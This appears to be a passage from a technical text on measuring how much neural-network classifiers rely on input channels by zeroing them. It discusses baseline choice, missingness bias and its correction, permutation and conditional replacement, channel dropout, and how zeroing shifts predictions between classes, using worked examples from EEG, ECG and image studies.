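Zeroing a channel can produce a large accuracy drop even when the channel carries no information. Suppose a fault detector has a pressure sensor that reads 100 in every recording, normal or faulty. Training may still give the sensor a weight of 0.05 in the fault logit, because a constant input has the same effect as the model's constant term. The sensor then adds 5 to every fault logit, and the constant term subtracts 5. Zeroing the sensor lowers every fault logit by 5, and the detector may then miss every fault. The network depends on the sensor in the sense that a reading of zero would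 ruin its output, but it doesn't use the sensor to tell faulty recordings from normal ones. Replacing the reading with its mean, 100, changes nothing, so the accuracy drop is zero.

The mean has a similar advantage in any linear model. Replacing $x_j$ with its mean leaves the average logits over the dataset unchanged, because the differences between $x_j$ and its mean average to zero. Deep networks are not linear, and no single value is certain to be neutral for them.

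### Inputs unlike any in the training data

A zeroed channel can be abnormal even if zero is a normal value. A standardised EEG signal passes through zero many times a second, but it never stays there for half a minute. The network has probably never processed a flat channel alongside 18 active ones, and its training did not ensure a sensible output for that input.

Zeroing also breaks the relations between channels. In an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, the signal called lead II equals lead I plus lead III at every moment, because the three leads measure voltages between the same three points on the body. If an analyst zeroes only lead II, no heart could produce the resulting recording.

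Zeroing one channel can change how the network processes the others. *MedMamba* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for medical recordings that normalises all channels together at each time step before mixing them. This kind of layer subtracts the average of the channels and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose four channels have the values 6, 2, −2 and −6. Their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 4.47, so the second channel becomes 0.45. If the analyst zeroes the first channel, the average falls to −1.5 and the standard deviation to 2.96. The second channel then becomes 1.18, more than double its earlier normalised value, although its recording is the same.

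Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, causes a different mismatch. In inference mode it uses averages and standard deviations stored during training, which may not match those of the signals produced when a channel is held constant.

The boundary between real values and zeros can also activate filters that detect edges. Balasubramanian and Feizi found unusually high activations along the border of a zeroed square in a picture, and suggested that the sudden change triggered such filters. Zeroing a whole colour channel creates no such border. But in a network that slides its filters across electrodes as well as through time, a zeroed electrode between two active ones could have the same effect.

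Measuring the fall in the true class's probability instead of the fall in accuracy does not avoid this problem. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) shows that models systematically give unreliable probabilities for the kinds of altered input that explanation methods create.

### Missingness bias

A network's errors on unfamiliar inputs often favour particular classes rather than spreading randomly over all of them, a distortion that researchers call missingness bias. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that blacking out parts of a picture skews a classifier's predictions towards unrelated classes and hinders its use of the parts that are still visible. They also tested LIME, which hides many combinations of image regions to estimate how much each region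 matters. When the hidden regions were blacked out, LIME's explanations were inconsistent and no better than random ones.

The classes a network favours after zeroing often resemble the fill. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's tests, ResNet-50 frequently labelled prairie grouse as black grouse when part of the picture was black. It labelled pictures covered with scattered black squares as mazes or crosswords. As a result, covering squares at random reduced average accuracy to 18%, while covering the most important squares first reduced it only to 34%. The important squares tend to lie next to each other, so covering them produces a solid patch rather than a maze-like pattern. Ranking regions by lost accuracy would therefore have measured the pattern of the squares as much as the content beneath them.

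In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained a transformer to detect tumours in brain scans. It correctly classified an intact scan as "tumor", and did so again when given only some of the relevant parts. When they blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible, it classified the scan as "healthy". Across many scans, predictions shifted towards "healthy" even when they avoided covering the central area, where a tumour was most likely to be. Such a shift also distorts the per-class drops, which can become negative for the favoured class.

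Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class before and after the masking. Let $P_k$ be the share of intact items that the network assigns to class $k$, and $P'_k$ the share of altered items. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P' \,\|\, P) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P'_k \ln\frac{P'_k}{P_k}$$

It is zero if the shares stay the same and grows as they move apart. For instance, if a network predicts two classes equally often on intact inputs and 74% to 26% on altered ones, the divergence is 0.12. Computing it for a zeroed channel requires no labels and no further runs of the network, since the predictions are already there. (If the network never predicted some class on intact items but does so on altered ones, the formula gives infinity, and the analyst has to add a small number to every count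 first.)

A divergence above zero is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the replacement value is at fault. Suppose 60% of items belong to one class and 40% to another, and a network classifies them all correctly. If the network lost all information about the items, the most accurate response would be to always predict the larger class, and the divergence would still be 0.51. Removing a useful channel can shift predictions towards common classes in the same way, so a shift towards a rare or unrelated class is better evidence of missingness bias.

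### Correcting the bias without retraining

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction called MCal, which leaves the network alone and adjusts its logits. If $z$ is the list of logits for an altered input, the corrected logits are

$$R(z) = Wz + b,$$

where $W$ is a square table of numbers with one row per class and $b$ is a list of offsets. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected predictions for altered inputs match the network's original predictions for the same inputs intact. With four classes there are only 20 numbers to fit, and the fitting problem has no false optima in which the procedure could get stuck. Their runs took at most five seconds.

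Such a simple correction can work for a linear model because a change of baseline adds the same amounts to the logits of every item, and the offsets $b$ can subtract them. Deep networks may not behave this way, so the results on real images are informative. The table gives the divergence averaged over different amounts of masking, from none to fifteen sixteenths of the image.

| Images | Black fill | Average-colour fill | Further training on masked images | MCal |
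|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.007 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.009 |
| Breast tissue under a microscope | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.004 |

Filling the gaps with the average colour instead of black reduced the bias for chest X-rays but more than doubled it for breast tissue. So the mean, which is neutral on average in a linear model, can be a worse choice than black in a deep one. XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values also did worse than filling in the averages on a table of breast cancer measurements, with a divergence of 0.213 compared with 0.102.

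MCal's good results need two qualifications. Sridhar and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each amount of masking, and report that a single correction for all amounts usually did worse than further training. The method also optimises something close to the measure in the table, since matching the original predictions restores the original class shares. However, the corrected model's accuracy did not fall, and LIME's explanations of the brain-scan classifier improved.

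An analyst who zeroes channels could fit one correction per channel, on data kept apart from the test set. The bias grows with the fraction of the input that is missing, so the correction is likely to matter more for one colour out of three than for one electrode out of 128. But the number of values to fit grows with the square of the number of classes, to about a million for 1,000 classes, which makes overfitting more likely. The resulting accuracy drop also measures the network and its correction together, so a correction that has learned to compensate for the missing channel makes the original network look less reliant on that channel than it is.

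### Replacing the channel with something other than zero

The simplest alternative is to replace the channel with its training mean. This takes no more computation than zeroing, and in standardised data the two are the same because the mean is zero. Some researchers standardise each recording separately, in which case zero is that recording's own mean. The mean suits channels whose values cluster around it. A valve sensor that reads 0 for closed and 1 for open may have a mean of 0.5, a value the network has never received. For signals that all start at the same event, such as single heartbeats, the analyst can use a separate mean for each time point, which makes the replacement an average heartbeat instead of a flat line.

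To compute permutation importance, the analyst shuffles the channel among the test items, so that each item keeps its own label and other channels but receives real values for this channel from a random item. These values follow the channel's usual distribution but are statistically independent of the item's label, so they don't help predict it. With recordings, the analyst has to swap whole signals, because shuffling the time points within a signal would destroy its shape. Merrick's *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* traces the idea to Leo Breiman's 2001 paper on random forests, which are classifiers made of many decision trees.

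Because the result depends on which values the shuffle happens to assign, Merrick repeats it $K$ times and averages:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell\big(x_i^{(j,k)}, y_i\big) - \ell(x_i, y_i)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the network's loss on one item and $x_i^{(j,k)}$ is item $i$ with its $k$-th random replacement in channel $j$. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $I_j$ is an accuracy drop. Ten repetitions for 25 channels take 251 passes over the test set, compared with 26 for zeroing. Merrick also distinguishes the uncertainty due to the random replacements from the uncertainty due to the choice of test items. More repetitions reduce only the first. To estimate the second, it is safer to average the $K$ results for each item before computing a standard error, because repeated results for the same item are not independent.

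Shuffling keeps each channel's values realistic but still breaks the relations between channels. It also supplies false evidence, whereas zeroing supplies none. Suppose two channels always equal the true class, which is +1 or −1, and a network predicts the sign of $1.1\,x_1 + x_2$. Zeroing either channel leaves every prediction correct. If the classes are equally common, shuffling $x_1$ gives half the items a value of the wrong sign, which outweighs $x_2$, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Shuffling $x_2$ has no effect. A permutation score therefore measures how much accuracy falls when a channel carries false evidence, and it can be much larger than the score from zeroing.

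Conditional replacement preserves the relations between channels. The analyst draws a new value for channel $j$ from its distribution given all the other channels, $p(x_j \mid x_{-j})$, so the completed input looks like real data. This requires a second model to generate plausible values. Training one can take a lot of computation, and Sridhar and colleagues note that these models can introduce artefacts of their own.

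A good generator may also put back what the analyst tried to remove. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog with its snout covered: a model that fills the gap with the most likely content will draw another snout. With an ECG, a perfect generator would restore lead II exactly from leads I and III, so the accuracy drop would be zero even for a network that used only lead II. Conditional replacement thus measures the network's reliance on information in a channel that can't be predicted from the other channels, which may be a small part of its total reliance on that channel.

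Balasubramanian and Feizi's remedy, layer masking, needs no fill colour. It carries the mask through the network and, at each convolutional layer, extends the visible area slightly by averaging neighbouring values, so that filters near the border have no sudden edge to detect. ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of photographs correctly when small squares masked half of each one. But the method applies the same mask to every colour, so it can hide parts of an image but can't remove one colour throughout.

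### Imitating a disconnected electrode

For some sensors, there is a natural way to represent a missing signal. An electrode that loses contact picks up a hum from lights, power lines and nearby electronics at the mains frequency of 50 or 60 Hz, rather than returning a flat line. In *Novel methods for elucidating modality importance in multimodal electrophysiology classifiers*, Ellis, Sendi and colleagues (2023) argue that a classifier should have learned to ignore this hum because it is so common in recordings, which makes it a more neutral replacement than zeros.

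They tested the idea on a convolutional network that classifies 30-second stretches of sleep into five classes: awake, REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, and three stages of non-REM sleep, NREM1 to NREM3. The network received one EEG signal, one EMG signal from muscles, and one electrooculogram (EOG), which records eye movements. They used 42,218 stretches from 22 people with insomnia and repeated the experiment with ten random splits of the people into training, validation and test groups.

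They replaced each signal's values first with zeros, and then with a 50 Hz sine wave of amplitude 0.1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The data were standardised so that an ordinary signal has a standard deviation of 1. They counted the test items for every combination of true and predicted class, and reported the percentage change in each count. For correct predictions, this change is a relative score like the one in the depression study with 19 electrodes, computed separately for each class.

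The two replacements mostly gave the same order of importance. EMG mattered little, and EEG mattered most for correctly recognising every class except NREM1, for which EOG mattered most. But several changes were significantly larger with the simulated hum. When the network mistook waking periods for REM sleep, the relative importance of EEG and EOG depended on the replacement.

Ellis and colleagues take the larger effects as evidence for using a replacement suited to the field. But a larger score isn't necessarily more accurate, and the study has no known correct answer to compare the scores with. With three signals and 25 combinations of classes, there could also be up to 75 significance tests, and about four of those would come out positive by chance at the 5% level.

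The simulated hum is less realistic than it sounds. The recordings have 100 samples per second, exactly two for each cycle of a 50 Hz wave. With phase $\varphi$, the $n$-th sample of the sine wave is

$$0.1\,\sin(\pi n + \varphi) = 0.1\,(-1)^n \sin\varphi,$$

so the wave becomes a value that alternates in sign, and if it starts at phase zero it vanishes completely. Only the random noise is then left. Ellis and colleagues also standardised each electrode within each recording. An electrode disconnected all night would have gone through the same step, which would have enlarged its hum to a standard deviation of 1. The replacement has a standard deviation between 0.10 and 0.14, so it is much closer to a flat line than to a real disconnected electrode. It is notable that such a small disturbance changed several scores. Real samples of a disconnected electrode, recorded with the same equipment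 and processed in the same way, would be a better test of the idea.

### Training the network on missing channels

A zeroed channel is a familiar input if the network was trained on examples with zeroed channels. To make their classifier more robust to missing or faulty sensors, He and colleagues use channel dropout, which sets whole channels to zero at random in each training example. They drop each channel with a probability of 0.3 in ECG data and 0.1 in EEG and movement data. With 12 ECG leads, an average of 3.6 are missing from each example, and only about 1.4% of examples contain all of them. Since the data are standardised, zero is the channel's average, so the network is trained on many examples with flat lines at the average.

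Training with channel dropout differs slightly from zeroing a channel later. Channel dropout multiplies the remaining channels by $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the dropout probability, to keep the overall size of the input roughly constant. With $p = 0.3$, they become 43% larger. An analyst who zeroes one channel after training normally leaves the others at their original size.

A more important drawback is that training with missing channels changes how much the network relies on each channel. *The Penalty Imposed by Ablated Data Augmentation* proves this for linear regression. Randomly replacing features with their means during training is equivalent to ordinary training with an added penalty. The penalty discourages feature contributions (weight times value) that cancel each other and favors those that rise and fall together. When two features are nearly identical, it favors using both equally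 over any other split, whereas a model trained without it could put nearly all its weight on one.

Channel dropout sets some features to zero and enlarges the others. This leads to a different penalty that discourages large weights, especially for features whose average is far from zero. With standardised features, it becomes the ordinary penalty on squared weights. In experiments with neural networks on three tables of financial and customer data, both kinds of training reduced their corresponding penalties, as the theory predicts.

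Channel dropout therefore suits someone who is designing a network and wants to measure its reliance on each sensor later. It can't show how an existing network depended on its channels, because the extra training would alter that dependence. Training a new network without the channel has the same limitation.

### Hidden units and rerouted predictions

Researchers face the same choice when they remove a hidden unit from an image or language model. They can set it to zero, to its average, or to its value for another input, which is called activation patching. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) set the feature maps of image classifiers to zero because average values could inject signals resembling real features. In many such networks, a feature map is zero wherever its feature is absent, so its average looks like a faint detection of the feature. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge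 that zeros can also create unnatural states inside the network, and they did not test activation patching.

Zhang and McMillan mainly asked whether a network that gives the right answer for a partly hidden image reaches that answer in the same way as for the intact image. They started from a common test of attribution methods, which reveals an image's pixels in order of their supposed importance and records the probability of the predicted class along the way. A high average probability counts as evidence that the method found the right pixels. They wrote a program that searches directly for the order with the highest average.

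They then looked for the feature maps that supported the original prediction. For each intact image, they removed feature maps from a late layer one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered the probability most, until it had fallen by half. They ran the pixel test again with those feature maps removed. If the partly hidden images depended on the same feature maps as the intact image, the score should have fallen sharply.

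With the pixel orders from Zhang and McMillan's search program, 79% of the score remained in the classifier VGG16 and 82% in ResNet-50. With the other methods in the comparison, between 36% and 46% remained. Removing the same number of randomly chosen feature maps left about 99.5%, so the losses depended on which feature maps were removed, not on how many. Zhang and McMillan use the term "pathway rerouting" to mean that the masked image produces the same answer through different internal features. Their search could also start from an all-black picture and make convolutional networks predict a requested class in at least 93% of attempts, although the picture contained no evidence for that class.

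Blocking any step of the search that moved the network's internal values further from their values for the intact image suppressed most of the rerouting. One version of this filter reduced the success rate on black pictures to about 0.1%. The evidence is weaker for transformers. In the one tested, removing the image tokens that supported the original prediction did not distinguish the search program from two established methods.

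Zeroing a channel involves no such search, so there is no reason to expect rerouting on the same scale. But rerouting could still explain a small accuracy drop, because the network may use a channel on intact inputs and switch to other features when the channel is zeroed. An analyst can check for this by adapting Zhang and McMillan's test: find the feature maps that support the predictions on intact items, then remove those maps with the channel intact and again with it zeroed. If accuracy collapses on the intact items but holds up on the zeroed ones, the network is relying on different features when the channel is zeroed, and the small drop doesn't mean that it ignored the channel on intact inputs.

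## Negative scores and confusion between classes

A channel has a negative score when zeroing it makes the network more accurate. More wrong predictions become right than right ones become wrong, so $c$ exceeds $b$ and $\Delta_j$ is negative. A negative score does not necessarily mean that the channel was harming the network. *Air Quality Downscaling with Station-Guided Pseudo-Supervision* interprets negative scores as possible signs of noise, redundancy or local overfitting.

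Redundancy by itself would give a score near zero, because the network could get the same information from other channels. Noise or overfitting could explain a negative score. But accuracy can also rise because the zeros make the network predict one class more often and another less often, even when the channel carries useful information.

Some studies have no negative scores to explain. In the particle accelerator study, no channel had a negative average. Other studies remove negative scores by definition. *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (2026) zeroed each of 20 EEG channels and defined its importance as

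$$\max(0,\ \text{AUC}_{\text{intact}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{zeroed}}),$$

where AUC is the probability that the decoder gives a random positive item a higher score than a random negative one. A channel whose removal helped gets a zero. This rule can also make useless channels look useful. Suppose a channel has no real effect, but its measured score varies from person to person in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. Replacing the negative scores with zeros before averaging gives a mean of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4 points, instead of zero.

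### Confusion matrices, recall and precision

A confusion matrix has one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class. The entry $n_{kl}$ is the number of items of class $k$ that the network assigns to class $l$, so the correct predictions lie on the diagonal. Two ratios describe how well the network handles class $k$:

$$\text{recall}_k = \frac{n_{kk}}{\sum_l n_{kl}}, \qquad \text{precision}_k = \frac{n_{kk}}{\sum_l n_{lk}}.$$

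Recall for a class is the number of correct predictions of that class divided by the row total, which is the number of items that belong to the class. Precision is the same number divided by the column total, which is the number of items the network assigns to the class. Low recall means that the model misses many objects of a class, and low precision means that many of its predictions of that class are wrong (*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, 2025).

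In an example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a small network learned from 400 real photographs each of cats, dogs and automobiles, but only 90 of trucks. The test set had 150 photographs of each class. The table gives the diagonal and column totals of the confusion matrix, and the two ratios calculated from them.

| Class | Correct predictions | All predictions of this class | Recall | Precision |
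|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 60 | 137 | 40% | 44% |
| Dog | 95 | 181 | 63% | 52% |
| Automobile | 134 | 264 | 89% | 51% |
| Truck | 13 | 18 | 9% | 72% |

The network's recall for automobiles is 89%, by far the highest of the four classes. But it labelled 264 pictures "automobile" when there were only 150 automobiles, and its precision for that class is only 51%. The pictures it mislabelled included 103 of the 150 trucks. A network that labelled every picture "automobile" would have a recall of 100% for automobiles, so a rise in recall can mean only that the network is predicting the class more often.

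### A class that gains when the network gets worse

The per-class drop is a loss of recall, so it has the same weakness. For example, a test set might have 100 items in each of three classes.

| True class | Intact: A | Intact: B | Intact: C | Zeroed: A | Zeroed: B | Zeroed: C | Per-class drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 95 | 5 | 0 | −15 |
| B | 10 | 85 | 5 | 40 | 55 | 5 | 30 |
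| C | 0 | 5 | 95 | 5 | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| All predictions | 90 | 110 | 100 | 140 | 65 | 95 | |

Accuracy falls from 86.7% to 80.0%, a drop of 6.7 points. Class A nevertheless has a score of −15, as if the network recognised A better without the channel. The column totals show that the network now predicts A 140 times instead of 90. It finds 15 more of the A items, but it also labels 30 more B items and five C items as A, so its precision for A falls from 89% to 68%.

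The F1 score combines recall and precision. For class $k$ it equals $2n_{kk}$ divided by the sum of the class's row and column totals. For A it falls from 84.2% to 79.2%, so zeroing the channel makes the network worse at A by this measure. Recall and precision change in the opposite directions for class B. Its recall falls by 30 points while its precision rises from 77% to 85%, because the network predicts B less often.

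If $N_k$ is the number of test items in class $k$ and $\Delta_{j,k}$ is the per-class drop, the overall drop is an average of the per-class drops weighted by class frequency:

$$\Delta_j = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{N_k}{N}\,\Delta_{j,k}$$

The number of items in each class can change the sign of the overall drop. Suppose the test set contained 1,000 items of class A and still 100 each of B and C, with the same recalls. The overall drop would be $(1000 \times (-15) + 100 \times 30 + 100 \times 5)/1200$, or −9.6 points. The network and the channel are unchanged, but the channel now appears harmful. Balanced accuracy would still fall by 6.7 points.

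Class frequencies matter in real data too. *CANN* (2026) describes a model that sorts virus genomes into families. One of its tests used 619 genomes from 49 families, so many families had only a few members. The analysts masked one block of input features at a time by replacing it with its average, without retraining. Among the blocks of one type, masking the block for sequences of length five reduced balanced accuracy the most but had a smaller effect on overall accuracy, so much of the loss must have been in small families.

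An average over many classes can also hide large losses in a few of them. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) switched off single feature maps inside image classifiers, rather than input channels, and measured the loss of accuracy in each class. They were responding to a finding that feature maps specialised in one class matter little for overall accuracy. In a classifier for 365 kinds of places, switching off a feature map that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but recall fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, losing 23 points in one of them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

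Zhou and colleagues summarise each feature map by its largest class drop. With 365 classes, the largest drop will usually be positive even if the changes are due only to chance. They had 200 test pictures per class, so if ten predictions in each class flipped at random, the standard error of a class drop would be 1.6 points, and the largest of the 365 drops would average between four and five points. The 23-point loss for youth hostels is far larger. Some classes also gained slightly, and Zhou and colleagues found no meaningful connection between those classes and the feature map, which is consistent with chance.

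### How zeroing moves predictions between classes

A prediction depends on the differences between logits. Suppose the network classifies an item of class $y$ correctly, and its logit for $y$ exceeds the logit for a rival class $c$ by a margin $m = z_y - z_c$. Zeroing a channel changes the two logits by $\delta_y$ and $\delta_c$. The rival overtakes the true class if

$$\delta_c - \delta_y > m.$$

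The logits of the correct class and a rival class may both rise, and the network will still misclassify the item if the rival's rises enough to overtake the other. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) found this effect in CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with a text for each class. A correction meant to bring the representations of pictures and texts closer together raised some classes' scores more than others. The size of this bias predicted which classes the model then chose too often.

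In the example with three classes, A gained 45 predictions from B and five from C, as happens when A's logit rises relative to the others. Removing a channel can raise a logit if the channel carried evidence against that class. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. The presence of a feature suppresses a unit in the network, so the unit responds more strongly when the feature is missing. In their example, an image classifier recognises an Irish setter partly by the absence of other breeds' snouts, such as the Sussex spaniel's. Removing the snout from a picture of a spaniel could therefore raise the score for "Irish setter".

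Hesse and colleagues point out that evidence against a class seldom appears in pictures of that class, because those pictures rarely contain the feature that suppresses its score. They therefore measure how the inputs affect the score for one class on pictures of other classes. The same idea applies to a zeroed channel. The accuracy drop for class A counts only items in row A of the confusion matrix, but the loss of evidence against A shows mainly in column A, as items from B and C that the network now labels A.

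A shift can also make the overall score negative. In the next example, there are two classes with 100 items each.

| True class | Intact: A | Intact: B | Zeroed: A | Zeroed: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 85 | 15 |
| B | 5 | 95 | 15 | 85 |

The intact network predicts B 135 times, although only 100 items belong to that class. Suppose zeroing the channel raises A's logit by 0.8 relative to B's on every item. Predictions then change from B to A wherever B was ahead by less than 0.8, which includes 25 items of class A and 10 of class B. The network gains 15 correct predictions and accuracy rises from 77.5% to 85.0%, so the drop is −7.5 points.

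Under this assumption, the intact network's boundary between A and B was in the wrong place, and zeroing the channel happened to move it to a better one. The channel's values did not mislead the network about individual items. An analyst could have obtained the same 85% by leaving the channel alone and adding 0.8 to every A logit.

### The aquarium without red

Zeroing a colour channel improved recognition of a class in an experiment by Barberan, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2021). In *NeuroView*, they rebuilt standard image classifiers so that every hidden unit feeds directly into the final linear classifier, which lets people read each unit's weight for each class. They trained the networks on ten kinds of scenes, zeroed the red, green or blue channel in the validation pictures, and published results for five of the ten classes. The table shows recall with and without red for VGG11, an ordinary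 classifier, and for its NeuroView version.

| Scene | VGG11, intact | VGG11, no red | NeuroView, intact | NeuroView, no red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquarium | 88% | 84% | 91% | 98% |
| Ballroom | 88% | 32% | 88% | 74% |
| Barn | 95% | 0% | 94% | 63% |
| Baseball field | 95% | 0% | 98% | 64% |
| Badlands | 95% | 0% | 90% | 25% |

Barberan and colleagues explain the rise for aquariums by saying that removing red makes the pictures look more like a typical blue image. They also infer that the NeuroView network relies more on texture than on colour for this class, because recall remained at 85% without green and 89% without blue. These two explanations do not fit together well, because if colour hardly mattered for recognising an aquarium, making the picture bluer should not help much.

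A general shift towards "aquarium" would explain the rise equally well. Zeroing red gives every scene a blue-green tint, and the network may have labelled tinted barns and deserts as aquariums too. Without red it misclassified 37% of barns, 26% of ballrooms, 36% of baseball fields and 75% of badlands. If the classes were equally large and all these errors went to "aquarium", precision for aquariums would be $98/(98+174)$, or 36%. If none did, it could be close to 100%. We cannot tell which case is closer to the truth from recall for five classes, and images from the other five may also have been mislabelled as aquariums.

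Results from the ordinary VGG11 suggest that such shifts occur. Without red, it recognised no barns, baseball fields or badlands scenes. Random guessing among ten classes would have got about a tenth of them right, so the altered colours must have pushed the predictions towards other classes, a form of missingness bias. "Aquarium" may have been one of them, since its recall fell by only four points.

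The rise for aquariums from 91% to 98% could also be due to chance. If there were 100 pictures per class, at least seven would have to change from wrong to right. With seven such changes and none in the other direction, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.016. With nine improvements and two new errors, which would produce the same percentages, the p-value is 0.065. Even the smaller p-value would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 15 combinations of class and colour for that network. Accuracy for ballrooms also rose without blue, from 88% to 89%, or one picture in 100. Barberan and colleagues connect this rise with the finding that "sky" counts against "ballroom" in the NeuroView network, which would be an encoded absence, but a difference of one point is too small to support that connection.

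### What newer studies publish

Recent studies that zero input channels seldom publish a confusion matrix for the altered inputs. *SleepStageNet*, which classifies sleep into five stages from five channels, gives confusion matrices for the intact network. For each zeroed channel, it gives only the fall in Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Zeroing one eye-movement channel lowered kappa by 0.044, but this doesn't show whether the network began to confuse dreaming with waking or made other errors.

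*Spatial Immune Profiling and AI-Based Classifiers Identify Predictors of BCG Therapy Outcomes* describes a network that uses tissue images with 18 channels, each showing a different marker, to predict whether people with bladder cancer will respond to an immune therapy. On ten held-out patients, it correctly classified all five non-responders and four of the five responders. When the channel for either CD68 or CD11b was zeroed, it classified six of ten images correctly. A network that always predicted "non-responder" would get five right, so a total of six could reflect either a nearly complete shift to one class or errors scattered over both.

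*FDCN-C*, on decoding imagined movements from EEG, does examine the classes separately. It zeroes one electrode at a time and maps across the scalp how much the accuracy for each imagined movement depends on each electrode. The maps differ between movements, which the paper takes as confirmation that each channel plays a distinct role. The maps could also differ if zeroing an electrode shifted predictions from one movement to another, because recall would rise for one class and fall for the other. Precision would help distinguish these explanations.

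*Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification* (2026) reports AUC for each class instead of recall. The network receives the three colour channels of an image from inside the gut, plus two channels computed from them that estimate where blood is. Zeroing either computed channel lowered the average AUC by about 0.001. Changes in the 11 individual classes went in both directions and were at most 0.007. Like the area under the precision-recall curve, AUC depends only on ranking, so a uniform shift in one class's logit doesn't affect it. These results therefore suggest that the network lost little ability to rank the images, but they don't rule out a shift in its predictions.

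The earlier sleep study with simulated mains hum reported the percentage change in every cell of the confusion matrix. The closest newer example, *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026), switched off attention heads, which are components inside a transformer, rather than input channels. The six heads seemed to support correct positive predictions in a two-class classifier. Without them, the classifier lost 257 true positives and gained 50 true negatives. With two classes, these numbers give the whole change in the confusion matrix. The classifier missed 257 more positives and raised 50 fewer false alarms, so it made 307 fewer positive predictions.

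The classifier's gain on negatives was at least partly a by-product of that shift. The paper suggests that some heads may occasionally reinforce competing signals. When the analysts switched off six heads chosen because they seemed to support correct negative predictions, the classifier lost only nine true negatives but 138 true positives. A component's effect on each class can differ greatly from the role an attribution method assigns it.

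### Ruling out sampling noise

A channel with no effect may still get a negative score. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) removed parts of the text, sound and video from 728 recorded remarks and classified the feeling each remark expressed. The model got 447 remarks right and 233 wrong both before and after the removal. Another 22 changed from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right. The drop in accuracy is −0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 1.3, so there is no good evidence that removing the parts improved accuracy.

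Some of the individual prediction flips were meaningful. In one case, the speaker described difficulty in getting educational resources. When the words "really difficult for me" and parts of the sound and video were missing, the prediction changed from negative to positive. The missing input had contained useful evidence, even though, going by the total score, performance improved slightly without it.

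The analyst needs the individual flips to compute a paired interval, because confusion matrices show only the net changes in each row. The change in the two-class example requires at least 35 flips, 25 helpful and 10 harmful. If those were the only flips, the interval runs from −13.2 to −1.8 points and excludes zero. But another 24 flips could have cancelled out within the rows without changing the matrices. The McNemar statistic would then be $15^2/59 = 3.8$, just short of significance at the 5% level. *Pretraining for Large-Scale Functional Connectome Fingerprinting Supports Generalization and Transfer Learning* uses the exact version of this test for each group of brain regions that it zeroes.

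Per-class scores need more caution because there are more of them and each uses fewer items. Classes with very low recall are especially likely to show gains. In the textbook example, the network recognises only 13 of 150 trucks, so zeroing a channel can lower recall for trucks by at most 9 points but could raise it by up to 91. Similarly, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) notes that if accuracy is already at its lowest possible level, it cannot fall further when an attention head is switched off, even if the damage is worse. The paper recommends using a continuous measure and comparing the results with matched controls on data not used to choose the head.

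### Testing for a shift between classes

If the interval excludes zero, the next step is to compare how often the network predicts each class before and after zeroing. In the three-class example, the rise from 90 to 140 predictions of A is a clear sign of a shift. A change in these counts can also be an improvement. In the two-class example, they go from 65 and 135 to 100 and 100, the true class sizes.

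Counting each kind of change separately, such as predictions that moved from A to B and those that moved from B to A, can also show whether the channel's effect varies from item to item. Suppose zeroing the channel adds the same amount $d_k$ to the logit of class $k$ for every item. A prediction can then move from B to A only if $d_A > d_B$, and from A to B only if $d_B > d_A$, so both kinds of change cannot occur. If 40 predictions move from B to A and 25 from A to B, the effect must vary between items.

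The analyst can test whether zero itself causes the shift by trying other baseline values. Replacing the channel with its mean leaves the average logits of a linear model unchanged, so if the negative score then disappears, zero was probably a poor baseline. In a deep network the mean may also cause a shift, so a score that stays negative with zeros, the mean and shuffled values is much stronger evidence that the channel hurts accuracy than a score that is negative with zeros alone.

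The malware detector in *Malformer* (2026) examines software in four forms, including an image made from the file. An all-zero image heavily skews the prediction, so the researchers instead zeroed the output of the image encoder, the part of the network that processes the image. The detector had learned to ignore such zeros because its training had included them. Accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. Zeroing the encoder's output removes the image's contribution at a later stage and can give a different score from zeroing the image itself.

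### The threshold control

A shift can help simply because the intact network's boundaries were badly placed. To check for this, the analyst refits the boundaries by adding an offset $t_k$ to each class's logit, without changing the weights. The network then predicts the class with the largest $z_k + t_k$.

1. Set aside some labelled items that are not in the test set.
2. With the channel intact, find the offsets that give the highest accuracy on those items.
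3. Zero the channel and find the best offsets again.
4. Compare the two adjusted networks on the test items.

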